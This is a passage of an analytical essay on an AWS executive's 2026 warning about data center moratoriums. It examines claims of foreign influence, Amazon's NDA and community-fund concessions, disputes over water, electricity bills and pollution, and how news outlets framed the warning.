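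Construction in 2026 also reflects permits from earlier years, so it can't show the effects of the newest moratoriums. Those effects should appear first in the number of approved sites waiting for construction, and later in computing power. Companies' statements about future spending are the best early sign, and Amazon's plans hadn't shrunk. On 29 October, six days after the news that it was giving up four data centers in Loudoun County, the company kept its spending plan for the year, and Jassy forecast that AWS sales would grow 40% in each of the next two years, D'Innocenzio reported. Amazon would be unlikely to forecast that growth if it expected to run out of places to build.

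## The claim that foreign countries are spreading misinformation

Garman suggests that some of the resistance to data centers has a foreign source. He writes that there are "widespread reports of various countries intentionally seeding misinformation" to trick Americans into slowing down. He doesn't name a country or cite the reports, although elsewhere in the post he links to Amazon's pages for figures on water and power lines.

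Garman gives his count of moratoriums in the next sentence, so a reader could conclude that foreign governments are behind them. Woollacott (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'*, came close to that conclusion, summarizing the post as suggesting that protests are "often prompted by hostile nations". Garman's literal claim is only that reports exist, and they do. Gil noted that President Trump had repeatedly made a similar claim without evidence.

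Arguments about foreign influence often run four claims together:

- Foreign accounts or news outlets posted about data centers.
- What they posted was false.
- Their posts reached many Americans.
- The posts changed what local governments decided.

Garman's word "misinformation" implies that the posts were false, and they could slow the country down only by changing decisions. Evidence that someone abroad posted about data centers doesn't establish that the posts were false or that they changed any decisions.

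### What the investigations found

The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report on Chinese users of ChatGPT. Alethea, a company that sells research on online threats, also covers Russia and Iran in *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). The social network X announced its own findings on 27 August, as Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. A Clemson University researcher then checked the accounts X had identified, according to Stan (2026) in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes suspicious posts that pro-AI groups had collected by early June.

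| Investigator | What it found | Why it blamed foreigners | How far the posts spread | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT accounts making comments and comics about electricity prices for X | Prompts in Chinese, hidden locations, uploaded work reports | Not meaningfully beyond the operation itself | Foreign accounts posted |
| Alethea | About 700 mentions in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media in six months, plus covert accounts | State outlets and known Russian operations | Not measured | Foreign accounts and outlets posted, and a few posts were false |
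| X | 200 accounts posting about AI and energy, out of 200,000 suspected Chinese ones | Its own investigation | No engagement for most, according to Stan | Foreign accounts posted |
| Pro-AI groups | Posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland | Location of the accounts | Groups could not quantify China's share | Foreign accounts posted |

OpenAI had unusually good evidence of who was behind the accounts because it could see what the users typed. The users asked for comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, and uploaded a report on how to keep social media accounts from being detected. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, so this looks more like a contractor with several propaganda jobs than a campaign devoted to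 stopping American data centers.

An account's location is much weaker evidence. Someone in Poland who complains about BlackRock, as one of the accounts did, may be working for a government, trying to get clicks or just giving an opinion.

Members of Congress mostly asked for investigations. On 4 June, House Republicans claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence campaigns linked to China (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). Gizmodo reported that they asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing by 18 June and cited work by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. A July letter to the Justice Department, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), cited the same institute and OpenAI. There were indeed "widespread reports" by October, but many traced back to a few private investigations.

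Walker writes that the June letter also cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. The estimate doesn't show that foreigners helped those campaigns.

### Whether the posts were false

Most of the posts these investigators described repeated American journalism. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, went through Alethea's examples and found thermal footage that PBS had aired and material from Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. One post in the pro-AI groups' collection, about failing water pressure near a Meta data center in Georgia, drew on *New York Times* reporting. The ChatGPT users based their comics on a regional newspaper's coverage of a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. TechSpot (2026)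 noted in the headline of *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* that the campaign used facts that "happen to be true".

Alethea did find fabrications. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, published two false stories about a data center in Hrazdan, Armenia. One, on a fake TechCrunch site, was about a "magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days", and the other, on a fake Gizmodo site, claimed that the data center's power supply could not support it. The stories are evidence that Russia is willing to lie about data centers, but they do very little to show that it lied to an American county board.

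In the American cases, the deception was mostly about who was speaking. According to Alethea, the Chinese users made one comic look as though a Maryland news outlet had published it. A reader in Maryland may trust a complaint about electricity bills more if it seems to come from a neighbor or the local paper, so disguising the source is wrong even when the facts are accurate.

Richards distinguishes disinformation, which is false, from malinformation, which is true but damaging material shared to cause harm, and argues that much of Alethea's collection barely counts as malinformation. Alethea replied that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they have realized they don't need to. That is a good reason to keep watching them, but Alethea is also conceding that "misinformation" is often the wrong word. Garman could answer that the complaints about bills are false whoever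 makes them, since he lists one version of them as a myth. But then American newspapers were spreading the same misinformation to far more people.

### How many people saw them

OpenAI found that neither the data center campaign nor a second one, about tariffs, had gained much authentic engagement. The accounts that X singled out made up 0.1% of the suspected Chinese network. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that these accounts had thousands of followers. Most of the accounts could still have received no engagement, because followers may ignore an account or be fake.

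OpenAI's admission that the campaigns failed is fairly credible because it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI needs data centers to run its models and would benefit if the public believed that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition. X's owner, Elon Musk, has a similar interest because he is building data centers for his own AI business, but the Clemson researcher, not X, found that most of the X accounts got no engagement.

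The 700 mentions Alethea counted average about four a day across three countries' state media, and the count doesn't show how many Americans read them. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that Darren Linvill, a Clemson professor who studies online influence, said Chinese state media mostly praised Chinese AI rather than opposing American data centers. Consistent with this, Alethea found only about 46 Chinese state media articles contrasting China's success in computing with American failure.

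The Facebook page "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers, the largest audience in any of these reports. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages making AI-generated images for different states, such as farmland with a message against data centers mowed into it. These pages probably reach more people than the Chinese accounts, but the reporting doesn't tie them to a government. 404 Media considers such pages an indicator of American political concerns. If that is right, the spammers chose data centers because Americans were already angry about them.

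### Whether they changed local decisions

None of these investigations showed that foreign posts had changed a vote on a data center. Alethea warned that the activity could lead to "stalled permits", but when Richards asked about its effects, the company said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official who tracked foreign influence, told PolitiFact that evidence of an attempt does not show that it succeeded.

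A related claim is that foreigners fund the opposition to data centers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute said that foreign billionaires had put more than $2 billion into advocacy groups that oppose data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's report, acknowledged "an organic opposition to data centers". Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* were skeptical of the funding claims. PolitiFact found no evidence for an energy advocacy group's claim that the Sierra Club was under formal investigation for taking Chinese and Russian money.

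The closest thing to evidence of a foreign effect on local decisions is in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. Masley (2026) writes that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups, and that such groups had helped block data centers in one or two places. Even if the funding was decisive there, it would account for a tiny share of the 120 projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. Paying American activists is also different from spreading misinformation.

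Much of the organizing was plainly domestic, and a few hundred accounts that hardly anyone read are a poor explanation for it. On 18 July, a group called Humans First held 142 protests in 42 states, including 18 in Texas, according to 凤凰网's *美国国内掀起反AI中心浪潮，特朗普污蔑：中国背后捣鬼* (2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report. One of the group's founders was Amy Kremer, a former organizer in the conservative Tea Party movement. In Calvert County, residents learned of Amazon's plan from a company job posting, and voters removed three commissioners four months later.

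### Trump's changing version

On 4 June, the day House Republicans sent their letter, Trump rejected the idea that China was behind the opposition, the Washington Examiner reported. Two months later he told Fox News that China was a large part of the reason for it and had spent a lot of money urging Americans not to build data centers, according to 凤凰网.

On 31 August Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers. Mathrubhumi (2026) pointed out that he did not repeat the allegation that China was causing it. The weaker claim may well be true, since a country can welcome a rival's troubles without causing them. But on 10 September, when Fox News asked why communities didn't want data centers, he answered that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing". Tuquero (2026), in *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?*, concluded for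 PolitiFact that such claims exaggerate the effect of real Chinese campaigns.

Other leading Republicans blamed domestic causes. Vice President JD Vance attributed 99% of the backlash to higher utility bills, and Governor Abbott of Texas admitted that Chinese propaganda was not the reason most Americans objected, according to Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers*.

### Amazon's other explanation

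In the speech at the House of Representatives on 24 July, the AWS policy executive Kellogg tied calls for moratoriums to affordability, growth and whether companies build "with communities or around communities". Kellogg did not mention foreign influence, although the House letter, the OpenAI report and Alethea's study had all appeared by then and a congressional audience would have known about the accusation against China.

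Kellogg and Garman could both be partly right, but their explanations call for different remedies. If foreign accounts were driving the opposition, Amazon would mainly need social networks and the FBI to act, but if residents were worried about their bills and felt shut out, Amazon would need to protect them from higher costs and tell them more. Garman's post offers money and an end to nondisclosure agreements, which fits Kellogg's explanation better than his own claim about foreign misinformation.

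Kellogg's account also has weaknesses. Kellogg said that calls for moratoriums are often about more than data centers, which risks treating specific objections as general anxiety. A resident who expects to hear cooling fans at night is objecting to the data center itself. Kellogg also said that communities spend years evaluating projects through public meetings and hearings before construction. But in Calvert County, some commissioners signed a nondisclosure agreement with AWS before residents knew about any project.

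### Why opponents object, and how defenders answer

Opponents object to the foreign-influence claim. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA told Axios that corporations point to "outside agitators" when they want to dodge legitimate criticism, and called the tactic "lazy and insulting". Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, said she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country asked her for help. Her evidence is anecdotal, but an online bot couldn't easily produce such requests.

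The accusation can also harm particular people. Kevin O'Leary, the television personality behind the Stratos project in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government". Richards writes that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence". Two Utah groups sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation, alleging he made such claims in at least ten appearances.

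Defenders of the claim have a case even without O'Leary's version. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, argues that China has a motive, because it subsidizes its own data centers while actors linked to its ruling party amplify American opponents of data centers. OpenAI points to a precedent from 2022, when a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a rare earths company, over its planned processing plant in Texas. Although the data center campaign failed, OpenAI considers it important for what it reveals about Chinese intentions.

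Investigators may mostly catch the clumsiest operations, and a better one could be working unnoticed. That possibility justifies further investigation and the removal of fake accounts. But an undetected campaign could have any amount of influence, including none, so the possibility doesn't justify telling a county board that its residents have been fooled.

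## What Amazon offered host communities and which harms it disputed

Garman's fifth premise is that the local harms of data centers are overstated or that companies can remedy them. Residents could be wrong about how a data center would affect their town even if they formed their opinions independently. In his post, Garman answers some complaints with figures and others with promises.

Amazon's promises matter most where they are concessions, meaning that the company gives up something it would otherwise keep. A goal it can miss without consequence is not a concession, and neither is a promise to continue an existing policy, though a town may be glad to have that promise in writing.

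### Which promises were new

Amazon promised to publish its energy and water use every year (Capelouto, 2026, *Amazon launches new data center commitments*). According to Gil, it also promised to work to ensure that its data centers don't raise residents' electricity bills, to create jobs with competitive wages, and to hold open houses about its projects. The company promised cleaner backup generators as well.

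| Promise | What it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with government agencies | Officials can discuss new projects | New term |
| More than $1 billion for host communities over five years | Money for education, training and conservation | New term, if it adds to earlier giving |
| Yearly figures on energy and water use | Totals as well as the efficiency ratio AWS already published | New term |
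| Protection for residents' electricity bills | Little, since Amazon had already made similar pledges | Existing policy written down |
| Cleaner backup generators | Less exhaust at the sites that get them | Aim without a penalty |
| Competitive wages and open houses | Depends on how Amazon carries them out | Aim without a penalty |

Amazon had made its pledge on bills before the post, when it signed the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge earlier in 2026. In a June letter, it affirmed that it fully pays for its own energy infrastructure. Amazon can't guarantee anyone's bill because state regulators approve the rates, but it could have made a real concession by offering to compensate households if its data centers raised their bills.

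Annual reporting goes further than AWS's earlier disclosures. Amazon already published a yearly figure for power usage effectiveness, which is all the electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The 2025 figure was 1.14, so cooling and other overhead added 14% to the electricity its computers used. A company can improve that ratio while its total use doubles, so totals are more useful. Figures for each site would be most useful to a town, because a company-wide total can't show how much water the local data center used in August.

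None of the new terms carries a penalty either, but the NDA promise is easy to check because a single NDA signed after 2 October 2026 would break it. Nobody can check the promise of "competitive wages" until Amazon says which wages it is using for comparison.

### How large the fund is

Amazon's Built Together fund is worth more than $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. That is about 0.09% of the $220 billion that Amazon planned for capital expenditure in 2026.

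That comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon's capital spending is worldwide and a town cares about what it receives. If 100 counties shared the fund equally, each would get $2 million a year. A rural county could train many electricians with that, but it couldn't build a water treatment plant. Capelouto writes that the money is for free community college, trades training and home energy upgrades. ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) also lists water preservation projects. Amazon says communities will help decide how to spend the money.

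It is less clear how much of the money is new. InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report, reports Garman's statement that Amazon had given over $1 billion to its US data center communities in the previous three years. That is about $333 million a year, more than the new fund's yearly average. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) describes the new money as additional. If Amazon also keeps up its earlier giving, the total rises to about $533 million a year. If the fund replaces that giving, the yearly amount falls 40% from its earlier level.

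Meta had announced a similar $1 billion fund in August. Companies competing for the same few sites now seem to need to make such an offer, which is good for the counties that have those sites.

### What the Pima County agreement hid

In March 2023 the procurement director of Pima County, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon Web Services about Project Blue, a plan for up to 10 data centers on 290 acres near Tucson. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the agreement barred the county from revealing the company's name or the existence of the talks for five years or until the project was complete. The county could still comply with public records law, but it had to give Amazon 10 days' notice before releasing anything so that the company could ask a court to block the release.

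The county agreed that, unless the law required disclosure, it would not tell its own personnel who would use the data centers, according to Arizona Luminaria (2025), which obtained the agreement through a records request. The outlet had earlier found that the public heard nothing about the project during at least two years of planning (Arizona Luminaria, August 2025).

On 17 June 2025 the county supervisors voted 3–2 to sell the land for the project. Tucson officials released some estimates of its water and energy use the next month. The county administrator revealed AWS's name that summer by releasing a memo by mistake. Supervisor Jennifer Allen, who opposed the project, said provisions like those in the 2023 agreement kept "even the policy makers from knowing who we are dealing with".

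NDAs have a legitimate use. A landowner who learns that the buyer is Amazon will ask for more money, and a rival who learns of the site may bid for it. Bisnow reports a widespread view in the industry that new data centers need NDAs. TJ Ciccone of Oracle told a Bisnow conference that almost every project goes through a public process that exposes all the information anyway. In Pima County, however, the supervisors approved the sale before the company's name was public. The argument about land prices is also weak there, because the county was the seller and its residents would have gained from a higher price.

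Secrecy around Project Blue helped lead the Tucson City Council to vote unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site, the Star reported. Annexation would have given the project city water. AWS later left the project, according to a county supervisor quoted in KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*. Amazon may have had other reasons to leave, but the secrecy agreement, which was meant to prevent trouble, had become one of the main complaints about the project.

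Officials outside Pima County also signed NDAs. Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight that Pennsylvania officials had signed for data center projects. In Orange County, Virginia, 10 local officials signed NDAs for Amazon's benefit, and an environmental group had to sue to get copies, Novaknown reports. Louisiana officials signed at least 54 after early 2024 for various projects, including data centers, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

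### Whether the old agreements still bind

Amazon's decision to sign no more nondisclosure agreements doesn't by itself end those already in force. On 3 October 2026, Novaknown reported that Amazon had not said whether it had released agencies from existing agreements. The Pima County agreement runs until March 2028 or the project's completion, whichever comes first. Amazon's involvement is now publicly known in Tucson, but the agreement also covers the content of the talks, so county officials may still be unable to say what Amazon asked for.

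Microsoft handled NDAs better. It announced in *Putting communities first* that it would stop using them with local governments, and it began looking for active ones to terminate, according to Urban Milwaukee. It kept NDAs for buying land. If that exception covers government-owned land, a case like Project Blue could happen again.

Amazon's promise about agreements with government agencies leaves a gap, because a contractor can sign one in Amazon's place. Officials in Wharton County, Texas, signed an NDA with VisionFirst Advisors, a consulting firm that has worked with Amazon, over a $10 billion Amazon campus near a town of fewer than 400 people, according to CRE Daily's *Amazon’s $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags*. Novaknown writes that WIRED asked Amazon whether the new policy covers contractors who negotiate for the company and got no answer.

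The promise also only permits officials to speak, whereas Pima County's own reform requires the county to publish a project's details, including the final user, 90 days before any vote. The supervisors passed it 4–1 in September 2025, with both supporters and opponents of Project Blue in the majority. All NDAs expire when the 90-day period begins, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. A rule like this binds every developer and its consultants, and it will still apply if Amazon withdraws its promise. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, went further and prohibited its officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

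### Why Amazon gave up its NDAs in October

Three days before the post, Representative Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, sent letters about NDAs to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, according to Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. Raskin asked about NDAs that hid taxpayer-funded incentives and exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026).

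The letters may have affected the timing or the wording, but they probably didn't cause the decision. A company seldom designs a billion-dollar program in three days, and Raskin's party was in the minority and couldn't force a reply. Microsoft's earlier pledge seems a likelier influence, because once one large developer will talk openly, a county has good reason to distrust another that won't.

*Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026) reports that by 23 October Google and Meta had followed Amazon in saying they would be more open about their data center plans. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) links the change to the station's investigation in Georgia, where officials had blacked out many pages of Google's agreement with a local water authority.

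Amazon was therefore giving up NDAs it had already started to lose, though it could have kept them in most of the country for a while. New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois had considered bills to ban NDAs in economic development deals, but none had passed when the AI Now Institute wrote its guide. Despite its gaps, I think the end of the NDAs is the most valuable concession in the post.

### Water

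The first "myth" on Garman's list is that data centers are taking all of the country's water, which hardly anyone believes literally. He writes that data centers' direct consumption is about 0.5% of direct industrial water use in the United States, and that golf courses use about 200 times as much water as all of Amazon's data centers. He says a typical data center uses 170,000 gallons a day, while Amazon's use less than 13,000 on average, which is as much as 42 households use.

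He has a fair point about the often-repeated claim that a typical data center uses five million gallons of water a day, which is 29 times his figure. Some very large sites may come close to that in hot weather, but a county that assumes it for every proposal will reject some projects because of an inflated estimate.

The 0.5% covers every company's data centers, but the golf figure covers only Amazon's, whose average water use is a thirteenth of the typical figure. For the whole industry, the ratio to golf courses must be well below 200. "Direct" use also excludes the water used to generate the data centers' electricity and make their chips, which critics count, as InternetUA notes. That water is often supplied in another state.

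Garman also cites a study that ranked data centers lowest among major industries in water withdrawals. Withdrawals count all the water a user takes, even if most of it goes back into the river. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which doesn't go back, so a ranking by consumption would be a harder test and would matter more to towns short of water.

The larger difficulty is that water shortages are local, so a town should ask about its own site. In a hypothetical company with 100 data centers, 99 might use 3,000 gallons a day and one might use a million. The average would be 12,970 gallons, just under the figure Garman gives for Amazon, but the town with that last data center could still have a serious shortage.

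The effect on local water use also depends on the size of the town. At Garman's rate of about 310 gallons a day per household, a town of 400 people uses roughly 48,000 gallons a day. A data center with Amazon's average water use would raise that by about a quarter, while a typical data center would more than quadruple it. Annual averages also don't show the hot days, when cooling takes the most water and everyone else wants more too.

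After Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, its developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched from water cooling to air cooling, which will use far less water. The switch supports Garman's premise that a company can remedy this harm, but it also supports the other side, because Beale made the change only after the city refused. Air cooling takes more electricity, and Beale said it would use less for computing to keep the site's total energy use the same.

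Outsiders have trouble checking any of these figures. Researchers have called for independent studies because no federal or state rule requires technology companies to report their water and energy use, according to InternetUA. The annual figures Amazon has promised would help, particularly if the company let outsiders check them.

### Electricity bills

Garman calls it "misleading and convenient scapegoating" to blame data centers for raising everyone's electricity rates. He says that among states with many data centers, costs rose in Illinois and New York, fell in Indiana and Mississippi, and grew more slowly than the national average in Texas. Where rates are rising, he blames an old grid, noting that about 70% of power lines are more than 25 years old.

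Independent evidence supports him. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand had grown more over the previous five years. This is because a utility has large fixed costs for lines and power plants, and when it sells more electricity, each customer carries a smaller share of them. A new data center can therefore lower its neighbors' bills if the utility has capacity to spare.

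A data center can also raise electricity prices if the utility has no spare capacity and must build more. The national pattern comes mostly from years before the largest AI data centers opened, so it is weaker evidence about a grid that is short of power. Cheap electricity also attracts data centers, which could explain some of the pattern even if data centers don't benefit households.

Amazon also commissioned a study from the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), which concluded in 2025 that Amazon's data centers paid the utilities it examined enough to cover the cost of serving them. Amazon's funding is a reason to read the method closely, but not to dismiss the result, since others can check a utility's costs and revenues. But the study covers less than residents are asking about, because a data center can pay for every line and substation it needs and still bid up the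 price of power for everyone on the same grid.

Data centers seem to be raising electricity prices on the largest US grid, PJM, which runs from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. InternetUA reports that an independent watchdog named them as the main cause of a 76% rise in wholesale prices there over a year. Utilities pay the wholesale price for power, then add the cost of delivery. If wholesale power made up half of a household's bill and the utility passed on the whole increase, the bill would rise by 38%. Many utilities buy power years ahead, so the increase reaches households slowly and sometimes only in part.

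Garman's state comparison doesn't test this. Illinois, which is partly in PJM, is on his list of states where costs rose. Virginia, which has the country's largest data center market and is almost entirely in PJM, isn't among his examples. A statewide average can also hide what happens to one utility's customers.

The grid's age is a weak defense of data centers. Garman writes that nobody had expanded the grid "before the demand arrived", but much of the new demand comes from data centers. If a line built in 1975 would have served a town well for another ten years but must now carry a data center, its age and the data center both contribute to the cost of replacing it. The practical question is who pays for the new line. Amazon says data centers should pay in full, which is a better answer than Garman's argument about blame. Whether households benefit depends on how state regulators write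 that into electricity rates.

### Generators and gas plants

Garman responds to complaints about pollution by saying that backup generators rarely run, and that when they do it is mostly for required tests, according to InternetUA. This is probably true of any single generator, but the number of generators matters just as much to a neighbor.

One campus proposed in Archbald, Pennsylvania, a borough of about 7,000 people, could have up to 574 three-megawatt diesel generators, according to Techstrong's *Follow the Lobby Money Part Three* (2026). Each would have a 2,000-gallon fuel tank, so the site could store more than 1.1 million gallons of diesel. If the operator tested the generators one at a time, for one hour each month, each would run for 0.14% of the year, but at least one would be running 79% of the time. During a power cut, hundreds could start at once.

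Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, so cleaner generators would benefit people who live nearby. How much they benefit depends on the wind, their distance from the generators and the hours the generators run. A county can set limits on distance and operating hours in a permit.

Backup generators are a smaller issue than power plants. *Amazon's Texas gas plant could be America's biggest polluter* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon is backing a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant for a data center in Pecos County, Texas, and that the plant's permit allows up to 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is roughly what seven million cars emit, though the plant's actual emissions could be lower. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, writes that the site may produce more greenhouse gas than any other in the country. Amazon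 says it is still committed to its climate goals, according to *Amazon defends climate pledge amid massive gas buildout* (Harder, 2026).

Carbon dioxide from the Pecos County gas plant harms the whole world about equally, so it isn't much of a local harm. But a gas plant of that size also emits nitrogen oxides, and it will run most of the time, unlike a backup generator. Because the plant won't connect to the grid, its costs will stay off other customers' electricity bills. Amazon would keep its promise on bills this way, but its emissions record would get worse as a result.

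### Local taxes

Garman's example on taxes is Montgomery County, Missouri, where Amazon is investing $10 billion. The project also comes with gifts to the county, including $3 million for emergency dispatch and more than $1 million for a community space at the fairgrounds, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County*. Those two gifts equal about 0.04% of the investment. Property tax on the buildings and equipment could bring in far more, and in a rural county with few other large taxpayers, it could fund schools and roads that residents would otherwise pay for themselves or go without.

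Such a figure means little unless readers also know how much tax the county and state agreed not to collect. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, reported that Amazon received up to $8 billion in incentives for a data center complex in Indiana in 2024, and $1 billion in tax incentives from Morrow County, Oregon. The group counted 32 states that offer data centers incentives, usually sales tax exemptions or property tax reductions.

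The group also chose a convenient comparison, setting the $8 billion against Indiana's $5.7 billion of state funding for health and human services in one fiscal year, though tax breaks of that size normally run for many years. Indiana may still gain overall if Amazon would otherwise have built in another state. To judge that, residents would need to know the taxes Amazon will and won't pay, the cost of new roads and services, and how likely Amazon was to build elsewhere. Only Amazon really knows how likely that was, and it has good reason to exaggerate.

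NDAs made that problem worse. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, told Michigan Public that developers control information to keep an advantage. Michigan Public writes that the agreements give developers an edge as they move from county to county looking for the best deal. A county that can't see what its neighbor offered may offer too much. If openness let a state negotiate an eighth off a package as large as Indiana's, the state would keep $1 billion, about as much as Amazon has promised all its host communities combined.

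## How news outlets read the warning

Garman's post takes about 12 minutes to read, so most people who know of his warning probably got it from a news report or only a headline. Between 2 and 7 October 2026, reporters presented the warning as his claim, wrote as though it were true, or explained why he had made it, sometimes doing two of these in a single headline.

### Gizmodo's "Not to Get in the Way"

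Gil covered the post for the technology site Gizmodo on 2 October, under a headline that paired Amazon's concessions with a warning to its critics "Not to Get in the Way". The quoted words are Gizmodo's. Garman had made a prediction about the country, which Gizmodo presented as an instruction to his critics.

The post gives that reading some support. Garman writes of "outright lies" and calls it "convenient scapegoating" to blame data centers for electricity rates. He brings up foreign misinformation and, in the next sentence, counts the moratoriums. He also warns that "a lapse in our nation's focus or resolve" could leave the country behind for good. A council member about to vote for a pause could reasonably feel that Garman was asking the council to step aside.

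A more charitable reader would see Garman's statement as a warning rather than a threat, because the harm he predicts would fall on the whole country and would come from the moratoriums, not from anything Amazon did to the people who passed them. He grants that change raises "important questions" and that the industry could do better in some areas. In the Fortune article *Amazon's answer to data center backlash*, Osmonbekov (2026) also quotes him describing the new fund as Amazon "providing resources and letting communities decide".

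But in that line the communities decide how to spend the money, not whether to have the data center. Garman barely allows for the possibility that a county could hear him out and still say no, so Gizmodo's headline is blunt but not unfair. Gil's opening is milder than the headline and describes a company trying to win critics over while warning of "major consequences for the U.S." if the backlash continues.

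Gil, D'Innocenzio for the Associated Press, and TechSpot's *Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns* (2026) all left out Garman's admission that the industry could do better. As a result, Garman comes across as more combative in their coverage than in the post.

### The money or the race

News outlets split in much the same way as the two titles Amazon gave the post. The title at the top of the page starts with the race, then adds the commitment and the investments. The title Amazon set for browser tabs and search results, *Amazon's approach to data centers: community-focused, sustainable and efficient*, doesn't mention a race.

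*Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities* (Bishop, 2026) put the pledge first and the threat to the US lead second. GeekWire, a technology site in Amazon's home city of Seattle, published the article at 2:05 a.m., ten minutes after Amazon's post went up. The post takes about seven minutes to read, so Amazon had presumably given Bishop the text in advance.

GeekWire's headline named "local opposition" as the threat to the lead, but Garman's "losing ticket" sentence was conditional on governments enacting the moratoriums. Local opposition includes residents who only complain at hearings. Gil also widened the warning by writing about the backlash. Garman's phrase about national resolve partly supports both readings, but they cover many more people than his sentence about moratoriums.

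D'Innocenzio led with the investment and described it as a reaction to the backlash. Because other outlets reprint Associated Press stories, this may be the version most Americans read. The story reports Garman's claims without endorsing them, and refers to "what he believes is misinformation". This wording is careful but makes a question of fact look like one of opinion, since his water and electricity figures are either right or wrong.

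The story also joins two passages of the post into one continuous quotation and reverses their order. Garman's sentence about the urgency of the buildout comes a paragraph before he mentions the moratoriums, but D'Innocenzio placed it directly after Garman's statement that the country can't afford to lose. This makes competition from other countries look like Garman's explanation for the moratorium warning. He probably does mean roughly that, so the change does little harm, but a reader would assume he wrote the sentences together.

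In North Carolina, WSOC TV led with the end of nondisclosure agreements, which mattered most to its viewers because leaders of nearby Richmond County had signed some. But the station used Garman's sentence about urgency in the international race as the preview text that appears when someone shares the story on Facebook and other social media.

Osmonbekov and TechSpot both presented the fund as an attempt to win over opponents. This is an interpretation of Amazon's motive, but there is good evidence for it, since Garman goes through the complaints and then offers money and openness. TechSpot also wrote of a backlash over "rising power bills, groundwater depletion, and severe noise and air pollution", as if data centers had clearly caused all of these. Garman disputes much of this, and TechSpot gave no evidence for it. TechSpot endorsed the opponents' claims about local harm, much as other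 outlets came close to endorsing Amazon's claims about the race.

### The numbers reporters added

Tom's Hardware put the warning first. In Uko's headline, Amazon warns that $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens the US lead in AI, although the figure comes from Data Center Watch, not Amazon. People usually call something a warning when they think the danger is real, so "warns" gives Garman a little more support than "claims" or "argues" would.

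Gil and TechSpot both handled the researchers' figures better than the Tom's Hardware headline did. Gil used a larger one, nearly $200 billion for the first half of 2026, but credited it to the researchers and kept it separate from Garman's words. TechSpot, which had reported the $68 billion figure in September, left it out of its article on the post and linked the word "moratoriums" to the earlier story.

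A TechRadar feature on 7 October set the warning beside a "$10.3 trillion buildout" in its headline. The $68 billion is less than 1% of that, though the percentage means little because the two sums may cover very different periods and places. The comparison still shows how much an outlet's choice of number can affect a reader, since opposition that looks like a crisis when only the $68 billion is given looks minor beside $10.3 trillion.

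Some outlets included polls in their coverage. D'Innocenzio reported that about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers. A majority were also very or extremely concerned about the effect on electricity prices or water supplies where data centers are built. This poll is more relevant to Garman's warning than a survey about data centers in people's own area would be, because it asked about policy. But a limit on the number of new data centers could be much looser than a moratorium.

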